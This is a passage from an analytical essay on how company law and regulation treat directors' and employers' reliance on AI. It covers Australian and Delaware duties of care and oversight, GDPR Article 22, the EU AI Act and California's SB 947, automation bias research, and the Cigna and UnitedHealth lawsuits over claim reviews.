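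The penalties followed in June. *Star Entertainment Group*, a summary by the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), reports that the court ordered Bekier to pay 700,000 dollars and Martin 400,000, and banned them from managing companies for six and seven years respectively.

AI came up because of the volume of board papers. Fasken's *AI in the Boardroom* (2026) explains that some directors argued in their defence that they had received too much material to read and absorb. Lee rejected this excuse. According to the court's summary, reprinted in Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier*, boards must control the information they receive and cannot excuse themselves by saying they were unable to cope with it. AI can help with 800 pages of papers, and Lee accepted that many directors were already using it informally to prepare. He thought boards should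 discuss this use and adopt formal policies on it "rather than just wink at informal 'shadow' use". In his view, technology may help directors understand their papers but cannot replace human judgement.

Lee didn't need these remarks to decide the case. The events were over years before ChatGPT existed, and nobody accused the directors of misusing AI. The remarks are therefore *obiter dicta*, comments made in passing that later courts don't have to follow. Bell has endorsed Lee's advice, but in a lecture, which isn't binding either. Other judges may still find both persuasive, since neither proposes anything radical.

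The non-executives lost the argument about their papers but won the case. Directors may learn more about AI from the parts of the judgment that affected the result. Under the principles Lee applied, directors can rely on management without checking everything, unless they know of something suspicious or would have known of it had they taken ordinary care. An officer is also not at fault for failing to take steps that would have made sense only with information the officer did not have.

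Suppose a casino's directors use an AI tool to search all of the company's records, and it finds an internal email about bags of cash in a private gaming room. Once they have read the email, they can no longer say that management kept it from them, and they have to ask questions. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise directors not to search. Now suppose the warning is on page 212 of the board papers, and the directors read only an AI summary that leaves it out. They did not know about the cash, but ordinary care probably required them to read the papers, or at least to make sure that somebody competent had. The summary explains how they missed the warning, but it is probably not a defence.

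An earlier Australian case suggests how far courts might let directors rely on AI. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the directors of the property group Centro had approved accounts that wrongly classified about 1.5 billion dollars of short-term debt as long-term. The judge expected directors to understand the accounts and apply an inquiring mind to them, though not to have "infinite knowledge or ability". An AI tool could probably have found this error in seconds. Directors who used one and then asked the auditors about the debt would have met the judge's standard. If the tool had missed the error and they had signed the accounts without reading them, they would have failed to meet it, as Centro's directors did.

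### When courts defer to directors

When a company loses money, its directors have usually made a decision that was bad, at least in hindsight. Courts try not to punish them for it, for good economic reasons. Suppose an investment has a 40% chance of earning 100 million and a 60% chance of losing 30 million. On average it earns 22 million, so shareholders with many other investments would want the company to make it. Directors who had to repay losses out of their own pockets would refuse. Courts also hold back because judges know little about running companies and see the decision only after it has failed.

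Australia's version of the business judgement rule, section 180(2), protects directors who meet four conditions. They must have decided in good faith for a proper purpose, had no material personal interest in the matter, informed themselves as far as they reasonably thought appropriate, and rationally believed that the decision was in the company's best interests. Under current case law, directors have to prove that they met these conditions, although some judges have suggested otherwise. In Delaware, courts presume that directors acted properly, and shareholders have to prove that they did not.

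Bell thinks it extremely doubtful that the Australian rule would protect a director who simply adopted an AI recommendation. The belief must be the director's own, and an Australian court has held that it is rational only if some arguable process of reasoning supports it. Another judge has required a conscious decision to act or not to act.

A director who follows a machine's recommendation can still pass these tests, however. The same court added that the reasoning need not be convincing. A director might think, "This system forecast our last 40 acquisitions better than we did, I have read its reasons, and nothing about this deal looks unusual." That is quite a good reasoning process. A director who votes for the deal because the system's box is green would find the vote much harder to defend in court. Bell expects litigants to demand directors' exchanges with AI and cross-examine them about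 the contents, so a record of an hour spent challenging the recommendation may help a director.

Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, ask why courts defer to directors at all. In their view, deference assumes that directors, even when they are wrong, are the main authors of the decisions they answer for, and that they know more about the business than a judge does. Neither assumption is safe if an opaque system supplies most of a decision. They would therefore limit deference to decisions in which AI only assists human judgement, because they argue that the business judgment rule would otherwise protect "not discretion, but abdication".

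One weakness of this argument is that the other reasons for deferring to directors still apply. Judges don't become better at valuing companies because the board used software, and directors who fear liability will still avoid good risks. If a board followed an AI recommendation and lost 30 million, a judge would be just as prone to hindsight bias as if the board had not used AI. So the use of AI may weaken the case for deference without eliminating it.

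Still, Montagnani and Passador are probably right about the extreme case, where a board lets a system decide everything, and courts would hardly need a new theory to agree with them. In *Aronson v Lewis* (1984), the Delaware Supreme Court explained that the business judgement rule has no role where directors have abdicated their functions. A board that hands over every decision has made one judgement, to trust the system, and a court could defer to that judgement if the board had tested the system properly. But the board would have made no judgement about the individual acquisitions for the court to defer to.

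The cases in between are harder, because a judge has to tell whether directors really used their judgement. Montagnani and Passador would look for evidence such as records of deliberation and procedures for dealing with strange outputs, and they want boards to record when they disagree with the system. But they worry that oversight will turn into what the sociologist Michael Power called "rituals of verification". A board can follow these procedures without using its judgement, and software could even write the records of deliberation. A judge would learn more by asking a few specific questions, such as what the directors changed in the proposal after discussing it, or which of the system's assumptions they had doubted.

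### Loyalty to the company, not the software

Montagnani and Passador also think that AI raises questions about directors' loyalty, and would have directors disclose any influence over, or benefit from, the AI systems the board uses. Suppose a director owns 10% of a firm whose software recommends acquisitions to the board, and the firm earns a fee on each one the company completes. She stands to profit when the board approves a deal, but an ordinary declaration of interests might leave this out because she has no stake in the target companies.

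That part of their proposal is easy to accept. More controversially, they think directors could be disloyal by negligently allowing a system whose aims differ from the company's, such as one that accounts only for shareholder returns where the law requires directors to consider more. Most lawyers would call this carelessness. The distinction matters because Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions but not for disloyal ones. If negligence in choosing software counted as disloyalty, a director could be personally liable for failing to read the software's settings, but not for failing to read a merger agreement.

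### Caremark and the duty of oversight

The business judgement rule concerns decisions, but directors can also do harm by not paying attention. In 1996 a Delaware judge considered a settlement over Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million because of employees' illegal payments to doctors. He explained that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to the board. The Delaware Supreme Court later confirmed that directors breach this duty if they completely fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

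Shareholders rarely win such cases, because they must show bad faith, not just incompetence. *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019) survived an early attempt to dismiss it. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it, even though Blue Bell made only food.

AI could make it easier to comply with the Caremark duty. A system that reads every factory's test results and reports positive ones to the directors would have given Blue Bell's board the information it lacked. But somebody has to decide how much the system reports. If it sends the directors 4,000 alerts a month, they won't read them, and a shareholder can later cite an important one as a warning they ignored. A system limited to ten alerts may filter out the important one, in which case the directors would not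 have consciously ignored it.

Delaware courts could therefore treat directors more leniently for knowing less, provided that they had set up the filter in good faith. Under Australia's test of reasonable care, a court could ask whether the filter worked well. Delaware courts could get closer to this by treating a board that never tests its filter as having consciously stopped monitoring, but shareholders would have to prove that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty.

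Montagnani and Passador cite a 2009 case about Citigroup as a sign that courts increasingly examine the quality of boards' processes. The judge examined the directors' oversight but dismissed the claim that they had failed to monitor the bank's exposure to risky mortgages. He did not want to use the Caremark duty to punish directors for misjudging business risks. The duty is therefore more likely to affect a board whose AI system misses contaminated food than one whose system recommends a disastrous acquisition.

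### A duty to use AI?

So far the law has mostly given directors reasons to be careful with AI, but several scholars think that not using it could also become a breach of duty. Directors have to inform themselves before they decide, and whether they have done so depends partly on what information they could have obtained. According to Bell, Godwin argued in 2023 that using AI to assist directors is likely to help show that they had a rational belief. Florian Möslein, a German law professor, thinks the duty to be informed may turn into a duty to obtain AI predictions. Patrick O'Malley expects judges to ask whether directors used every AI tool that could have added something.

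In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm. Neither had a working radio, so their captains missed weather forecasts that would have kept them in port. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Fifteen years later, he suggested that people are negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm.

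Suppose, for example, that the manufacturer's directors miss a serious problem in 10% of acquisitions, and each missed problem costs $30 million on average. A search tool that reduced the rate to 4% would save an average of $1.8 million per deal (6% of $30 million), far more than it is likely to cost. But if the directors also started to read less, and so became three percentage points more likely to miss a different kind of problem that costs $60 million, the added expected loss of $1.8 million would cancel the benefit. Whether directors ought to use the tool therefore depends on how it affects their reading as well as on how good it is.

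Company law will probably move more slowly than Hand did. Bell cites a Delaware judge's view that deciding how much information to gather is itself a business judgement, which courts are badly placed to make. Bell suggests that directors should increasingly ask whether they have consulted suitable AI programs, especially for decisions that involve a lot of data. But he resists the idea that boards must search everything available online. They often have to decide quickly, and he thinks they should ask whether they have enough reliable information for the decision.

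Natania Locke and Helen Bird, two Australian scholars whom Bell quotes, describe a dilemma directors could face. If they refuse to use AI because they can't exercise independent judgement over it, they may fail to act in the company's best interests, but if they use it, they may fail to exercise independent judgement.

The conflict is less severe if directors use AI mainly for things they can check. When a tool reports a pension deficit on page 212, a director can read the page. A duty to run that kind of search would leave the directors' judgement intact and might improve it. A duty to obtain an AI recommendation on whether to buy a rival would be more dangerous. If a board rejected the recommendation and its decision went badly, shareholders could use the rejection as evidence against it. A board that accepted could say it had followed the advice of the best available system, so nervous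 directors would soon learn to accept. Courts could reduce this pressure by making clear that the business judgement rule protects a board that rejects a machine's advice for reasons of its own, even if that advice turns out to have been right.

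## Does human approval keep a decision human?

Most of a company's automated decisions, such as whom to dismiss or refuse credit, never reach the board. Legislators have tried to keep these decisions human mainly by requiring a human in the loop, who must approve a system's output before it takes effect. This can also suit companies, since they can automate the work and still name someone who made the decision. But the record may not show whether that person thought about the recommendation for an hour or glanced at it for a second.

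### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

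The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee click a button. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase the errors. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

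The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the refusal to OQ because it had made no decision, and the lender could not have explained it properly because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. Workday and its customers divide control and knowledge in much the same way. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person affected invokes it.

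Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, points out that the SCHUFA ruling depends on the referring German court's factual finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. An employer whose managers dismiss nearly everyone a system flags might therefore be making automated decisions too. This is less certain because the SCHUFA case involved two separate companies, and the ruling was partly based on concern about the gap between them.

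A high rate of agreement with an AI's recommendations is ambiguous evidence that the human reviewer is making the decisions. Suppose 98 of every 100 recommendations are right. A perfect reviewer would approve those 98 and reject the other two, but someone who rejected two at random would have the same approval rate. Telling these reviewers apart requires looking at which recommendations they reject, and why.

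A European Commission proposal would have stopped treating Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi (2026), a digital rights group that objected to the proposal, reports that a draft compromise between the member states dropped the idea. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Britain, however, has replaced Article 22 in its own law with Articles 22A to 22D. These allow more automated decisions, subject to safeguards, and treat a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it.

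### What the EU and California require of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article specifies how many of the system's mistakes overseers must catch.

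SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported in May that the EU's legislators had agreed a later timetable, which gives companies more time to prepare. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The listed uses include hiring, promotion, dismissal and credit scoring, but not recommending an acquisition, so the Act does not cover most of a board's own use of AI. Montagnani and Passador argue that it still affects directors indirectly, because they authorise and supervise systems that the company can use lawfully only if it follows these procedures.

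California's law covers fewer decisions. On 30 September 2026 the governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which its sponsor's office had promoted as the first of its kind in the United States (California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026)). From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, but they may rely on one *primarily* if a person corroborates the decision (enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026)). If the reviewer cannot corroborate the decision, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. An employer that relied primarily on a system must tell the employee so in writing and name someone to contact. These rules are weaker than CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* suggested when it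 reported that employers could no longer rely on AI to decide to fire someone.

The Act's weak point is that a reviewer may corroborate the system's recommendation with the same data the system used. Suppose a warehouse worker's scanner loses its connection for 90 minutes, and the system recommends dismissing him for idleness. A reviewer who checks the scanner log will find the gap and can honestly say that the data support the recommendation. A short conversation with the worker's supervisor would reveal the fault. The Act lets reviewers consult managers, personnel files and witnesses, but does not require them to.

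The Act's enforcement provisions are mixed. Once someone has shown that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. That helps employees, who rarely know how much weight the software carried. But the civil penalty is only $500 per violation. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) lists amendments that removed workers' right to sue for damages, which leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. Legislators also replaced workers' right to a copy of 12 months of their own data with a right to a description of it. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), the Act is narrower than a bill of the same name that the governor vetoed in 2025, which would also have covered hiring, promotions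 and independent contractors.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

All these rules assume that people can find a machine's mistakes. Psychologists who studied aircraft cockpits had reasons to doubt this long before companies used AI to screen applicants. They described automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss problems it doesn't flag. Pilots make an error of commission when they shut down a healthy engine because a display wrongly reports a fire, and an error of omission when they overlook a real fire because no alarm sounded.

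Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested a possible remedy in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Volunteers performed a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer of these errors than those who were not held accountable. Holding people accountable for something narrower, such as speed, did not have the same benefit.

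A company can make its reviewers accountable and still get bad reviews. If a manager counts how many cases each reviewer closes per hour, a reviewer who stops to read an unusual file will look slow, while one who approves a mistake may never find out.

The same researchers and another colleague compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss problems that the automation missed, and just as likely to follow its wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss problems. The AI Act's awareness requirement may therefore help reviewers question a bad recommendation, but probably does less to help them notice what the system left out. Likewise, eight directors who all read the same AI summary may be little better than one at noticing that it omits a pension deficit.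 However, the experiments used short laboratory tasks, while directors have days to read their papers and strong reasons to care about the result.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that required human oversight. He concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies ask, and that the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and suppliers avoid accountability for them. He would require an agency to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before adopting it. Green was writing about governments, but nothing suggests that company employees are better at spotting a machine's mistakes. He may be too pessimistic about what people can do, since the accountable volunteers did improve. But his criticism of the policies still holds, because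 few of them required anyone to check whether the oversight worked.

### People and AI together

A reviewer who sometimes misses mistakes might still be better than no reviewer. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) examined this by pooling the results of 106 experiments. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together.

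On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. That shortfall was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination tended to beat both when people outperformed the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text, though far fewer experiments tested creative tasks.

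Whether keeping a human in the loop improves decisions therefore depends on the alternative. Giving managers a decent AI adviser will probably improve dismissal decisions they used to make alone, but letting them veto a system that already judges better than they do may make decisions worse. Csaszar and colleagues found much the same when they combined a model's ranking with an investor's. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used older AI, and many only showed people a prediction. People who can question a modern chatbot about its reasons might do better, or they might be more easily persuaded when it is wrong.

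### How review can add errors

A human reviewer can make a good system's decisions less accurate, as a hypothetical example shows. A system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The reviewer catches 30% of the wrong ones, which corrects 15 and leaves 35. The reviewer also overturns 2% of the 950 right ones, which adds 19 errors and brings the total to 54.

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer overturns fewer than 15 of the 950 right recommendations, or about 1.6%. In general, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of right ones that the reviewer overturns. Review helps if

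*f* < *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

If the reviewer still catches 30% of the mistakes, the limit falls quickly as the system improves:

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Review helps only if the reviewer overturns fewer than |
|---|---|
| 20% | 7.5% of the right ones |
| 5% | 1.6% of the right ones |
| 1% | 0.3% of the right ones |

A reviewer who was useful last year may therefore do harm this year only because the supplier has updated the software. The reviewer will also see fewer mistakes and get less practice at recognising them, so *c* may fall as well.

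The example treats every error as equally bad, which is seldom true. Suppose that all 1,000 recommendations are to refuse to pay for a medical treatment, and that wrongly refusing a patient is ten times as bad as wrongly paying. If each wrong payment counts as one unit of harm, the 50 wrong refusals made without review total 500 units. With review, 35 wrong refusals remain and 19 wrong payments are added, for a total of 369. The reviewer increases the number of errors from 50 to 54 but reduces the harm by about a quarter. The case for human review is strongest where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other and the reviewer can prevent the worse kind, as with dismissals and refusals of care.

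People may also value human review for reasons other than accuracy. An employee who loses her job may want a person to have considered her case, even if that person is slightly more likely than the software to get it wrong. Anderson's account of authority at work supports this wish. But a reviewer who approves the software's recommendation without reading it hasn't considered her case or made the decision more accurate.

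### Review when the volume rises

Much of the best recent evidence on review at work comes from software companies. A programmer who wants to change a program usually submits the change as a "pull request", and a colleague checks it before it takes effect. This review puts a human in the loop and leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double each engineer's output within a year. The officer chose the number of completed pull requests as the measure.

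The company reached the target in the tenth month, by which time AI had written about 90% of the changes. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to about 84%.

Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of the changes they reviewed. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the change and found nothing wrong. But the number of reviews with comments barely changed while the work doubled, which suggests that each person had a fixed amount of attention to give.

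Software quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and He and colleagues found no sign that programmers had to fix AI-written changes unusually often. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had achieved little, or the automated reviewers were good replacements. He and colleagues warn that their measures would miss many defects and anything that makes the software harder to maintain. Companies should also hesitate before applying the result to decisions about people, because a programmer can test a change automatically and undo it in minutes, but an employer may never find out that it dismissed the wrong person.

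The company reduced human review unintentionally. Its target counted completed changes, so managers could see the gain in output but not the loss of attention. A board that receives only the number of decisions processed and the average time taken would also miss such a loss.

Evidence from open-source software is similar but less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors appropriately, so a few very active people may account for it. Review was rarest for contributors the study calls "fleet operators", who apparently run many AI agents at once. Their rate fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% in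 early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI cannot explain all of the difference between them and other contributors.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made jointly by people and AI went through without any explicit review. About two-thirds came from people with no established responsibility for the code they were changing. Their changes got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than those of the project's core members. This is surprising, because newcomers are less likely to notice mistakes in the AI-written code they submit. The newcomers may have made simpler changes, or well-presented AI code may make reviewers feel that there is little left to check.

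### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Two American health insurers face lawsuits over whether their staff really made the decisions they approved. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's PxDx system compared a patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. The system passed mismatches to Cigna's doctors, who could reject them in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents that ProPublica cited, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

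Cigna disputed this account. It said PxDx was simple sorting technology that matched codes without using AI, and was meant to pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. Patients could still end up with the bill, however. Whether PxDx counts as AI makes little difference here, because a doctor can approve the output of a simple code-matching program as thoughtlessly as that of a neural network.

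Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They alleged that it had promised that a doctor would decide whether their treatment was medically necessary, but had let its PxDx algorithm decide instead. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to continue. He thought it plausible that Cigna had misread its own insurance plans if it let PxDx replace a medical director's decision. At that stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not decide whether the doctors had failed to use their judgement.

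### UnitedHealth's predicted stays

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, alleging that it used these estimates to stop paying for care that the patients' own doctors thought necessary. They also alleged that patients who appealed against such refusals won more than 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed.

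The medical news site STAT reported that managers had told naviHealth's staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay. If the target applied to each patient, an employee could not add a day for someone who was recovering slowly. If it applied to an average, the employee could add a day only by shortening another patient's stay.

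UnitedHealth replied that the lawsuit had no merit. It said that nH Predict helps families and carers plan what the patient will need and does not make coverage decisions, which doctors make according to the government's Medicare criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed five of the seven claims, mainly because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to proceed, because the company had told patients in its documents that doctors or clinical staff would make these decisions. He did not rule on whether nH Predict had replaced those doctors and staff.

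The 90% figure covers only the refusals that patients appealed. At an appeal rate of 0.2%, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals, of which about 180 would succeed. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the other 99,800 refusals could be far lower than 90%. But if even 10% of those were wrong, almost 10,000 patients would have lost care they were entitled to without appealing. A right to human intervention, like the one in Article 22, mainly protects people who know about it and are well enough to use it.

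In both cases, the surviving claims depend heavily on the insurer's promise that a clinician would decide. Another company could avoid that kind of claim by promising less, so patients can be sure of a human decision only if the law separately requires one. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or other qualified professional to make decisions about medical necessity.

### Meaningful human control

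Meaningful human control, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend as a remedy for responsibility gaps, also offers a way to tell real control from a signature. Santoni de Sio had worked out the idea with another philosopher, Jeroen van den Hoven, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many people wanted a human to approve each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought this missed the point, because a soldier who presses a button whenever a light turns green does not control much. They proposed two conditions:

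- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. If those reasons or facts were different, the system would behave differently.
- **Tracing.** It is possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

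The "system" here includes the people and procedures around the software. Neither condition requires someone to approve every decision, so a thermostat that keeps a hospital ward at the temperature the nurses chose may meet both. A review process may fail both even if a doctor signs every page.

If ProPublica's account is right, Cigna's decisions depended on very little about individual patients. Suppose a patient's file explained why she needed a test that was unusual for her diagnosis. The explanation could not have affected the refusal, because the software compared only codes and the doctor did not open the file. According to Cigna, the process suited its purpose, since a mismatch of codes is usually enough to settle a claim for a cheap, routine procedure. That could be true of most of the claims, but no one would have noticed the exceptions.

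Whether UnitedHealth's process tracked the right facts depends on how often staff departed from nH Predict's prediction, and why. If they regularly extended stays because a patient had fallen or had nobody at home, the process responded to the right facts and nH Predict was a guide, as the company says. If they kept stays within 1% of the prediction whatever happened to the patient, the process did not respond to those facts. UnitedHealth's records should show which is closer to the truth.

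The tracking condition is difficult to apply partly because somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant. A process that refuses expensive claims as fast as possible may perfectly track an insurer's wish to save money. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean moral reasons, but a patient and a finance director may disagree about what those are. In the insurance cases, the plans at least partly settle the question, because both companies had agreed to pay for care on medical grounds. A board that uses an AI system to choose acquisitions has no such document unless it has written down what it wants the company to achieve.

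Tracing often leads to someone other than the person who approved the decision. A doctor who signs 3,000 refusals in an hour may not understand how the list was made or what happened to the patients, so the signature alone does not satisfy the condition. Blaming the doctor for everything would also make them a moral crumple zone. The executives who designed the process are better candidates, since they would know how little time each claim received and how much money the refusals saved. If STAT's report is accurate, the managers who set the 1% target also had more control over how long patients stayed in care than the employees who had to meet it.

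## How can an organisation keep responsibility with people?

A company can settle who will be responsible for automated decisions before it lets a system make them. Most ways to do this are older than AI. Boards have long kept lists of decisions they won't delegate, and German employers have negotiated with workers' representatives over new technology for decades. Hardly anyone has tested these arrangements on boards that use AI, so some of the evidence comes from other settings, such as banks and X-ray departments.

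### Decisions reserved to people

South Africa's main governance code, the Institute of Directors' *King V Code on Corporate Governance for South Africa 2025*, recommends that a board approve a framework separating the powers it keeps from those it gives to management. A company that uses AI could add a third category for decisions that a system may make alone. All other decisions would need a person, though not always a director.

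Managers may gradually come to accept every dismissal that software proposes, although nobody decided that software should dismiss people. A list of decisions reserved for people helps prevent this, because somebody has to ask before dismissals can be handed to software.

Three criteria would cover most of what belongs on it:

- The company could not undo the decision at a reasonable cost. A closed plant loses its skilled staff within months, whereas a company can reverse a price change the next morning.
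- The decision affects someone's livelihood, as when a company dismisses an employee or drops a supplier that has no other large customer.
- The decision sets an aim. Changing the quantity that a system maximises can look like a technical adjustment, but it may alter thousands of later decisions.

Meeting any one of these criteria should be enough. The wording needs care, since a system could get round a limit of 100 job cuts by making four rounds of 90. A list of actions also misses the harm a system does by never proposing an option. Each year it might recommend against repairing a plant, until closure is the only sensible option left. Directors could ask once a year which options the system has been ruling out.

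The main drawback of reserving decisions for the board is that its attention is limited. A board that meets eight times a year for five hours has 40 hours, which gives it two hours for each of 20 decisions but only six minutes for each of 400. Most individual dismissals should therefore go to a manager who knows the job. King V allows this, since its AI practices call for human oversight and override in proportion to the risk, according to the summary in Clyde & Co's *King V Code enhances principles regarding AI Governance and Cyber Risks* (2025).

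The EU's Platform Work Directive allows only a human being to suspend or end a worker's account on a platform such as a delivery app. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law. However, reserving a decision for people determines only who makes it, and reviewers often approve what a machine proposes without looking closely.

### An owner for every system

Britain's Senior Managers regime deals with the problem of many hands in finance. It began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Regulators approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of responsibilities. They can penalise a manager if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, but they must show that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The regime has no separate role for AI, so responsibility for an AI system normally falls to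 whoever runs the part of the business that uses it.

Other companies could copy this by naming one owner for each AI system. AICD's *AI use by directors and boards*, which draws on interviews with Australian directors and experts, advises boards to make sure the company's register of AI systems includes those used by management, committees and the board itself. Companies can easily add an owner's name to each entry, but giving that owner real power is much harder.

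An AI system's owner must be able to stop it without having to persuade someone whose bonus depends on it. The company must also be able to work without the system. If a manufacturer has dismissed its payment clerks, the treasurer cannot switch off the payment system without stopping all payments. Running without the system for one day each year would show whether the owner could really stop it. The owner also needs enough time for each system, and someone who owns 40 can give each only an hour a week, even with no other duties.

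An organisation should set aside time to prepare for failure. *Governing AI in the agentic era* (Shaw, 2026) reports a lawyer's advice to put hard technical limits on what AI agents can access or change, but to assume those limits will fail and plan how to detect and repair the damage.

The evidence for named ownership is encouraging but weak. When British regulators reviewed the regime in 2020, most firms said it had improved behaviour, but firms have a reason to tell a regulator that its rules work. Ownership may also make people too cautious. A manager who answers for every harm but gets no credit for the profits will tend to stop useful systems.

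### The director's view before the machine's

People who hear an answer tend to stay close to it, a bias known as anchoring. AICD therefore advises that when a board uses AI during a meeting, members should contribute before anyone prompts it. A stricter version would have each director write down a provisional vote, the main reason for it and what would change their mind, all before seeing the system's recommendation.

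In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people do a nutrition task with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants followed wrong advice less often when the design forced them to think, for example by making them decide first, than when they simply received the advice with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, so directors may well find it tedious to decide before seeing an AI's advice.

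In *Who Goes First?* (2022), by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the tool's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. Writing down a view may make people stubborn as well as independent, which is a problem if the system is usually better than they are. A board could reduce this risk by asking directors who still disagree with the system to say what they think it got wrong.

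A director's first view is also less independent if AI has already shaped the board papers. AICD describes "digital twins", AI models trained to imitate how a particular director thinks, which the director can use to test ideas. Directors' questions to their twins may feed into the model that management uses to write board papers, and AICD expects this to improve the papers. But managers could also learn what makes each director suspicious and write papers that avoid raising those suspicions. Directors should decide for themselves whether management sees their questions.

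### Disclosing the use of AI

Bell proposes that managers tell the board how they used AI and checked the results, but this doesn't cover directors' own use of AI. New Zealand's Institute of Directors (2026), in *AI in the boardroom: A guide for directors*, advises managers to label AI-assisted content, cite its sources and disclose its assumptions and possible biases. Directors should say at the start of each meeting when and how they used AI to prepare.

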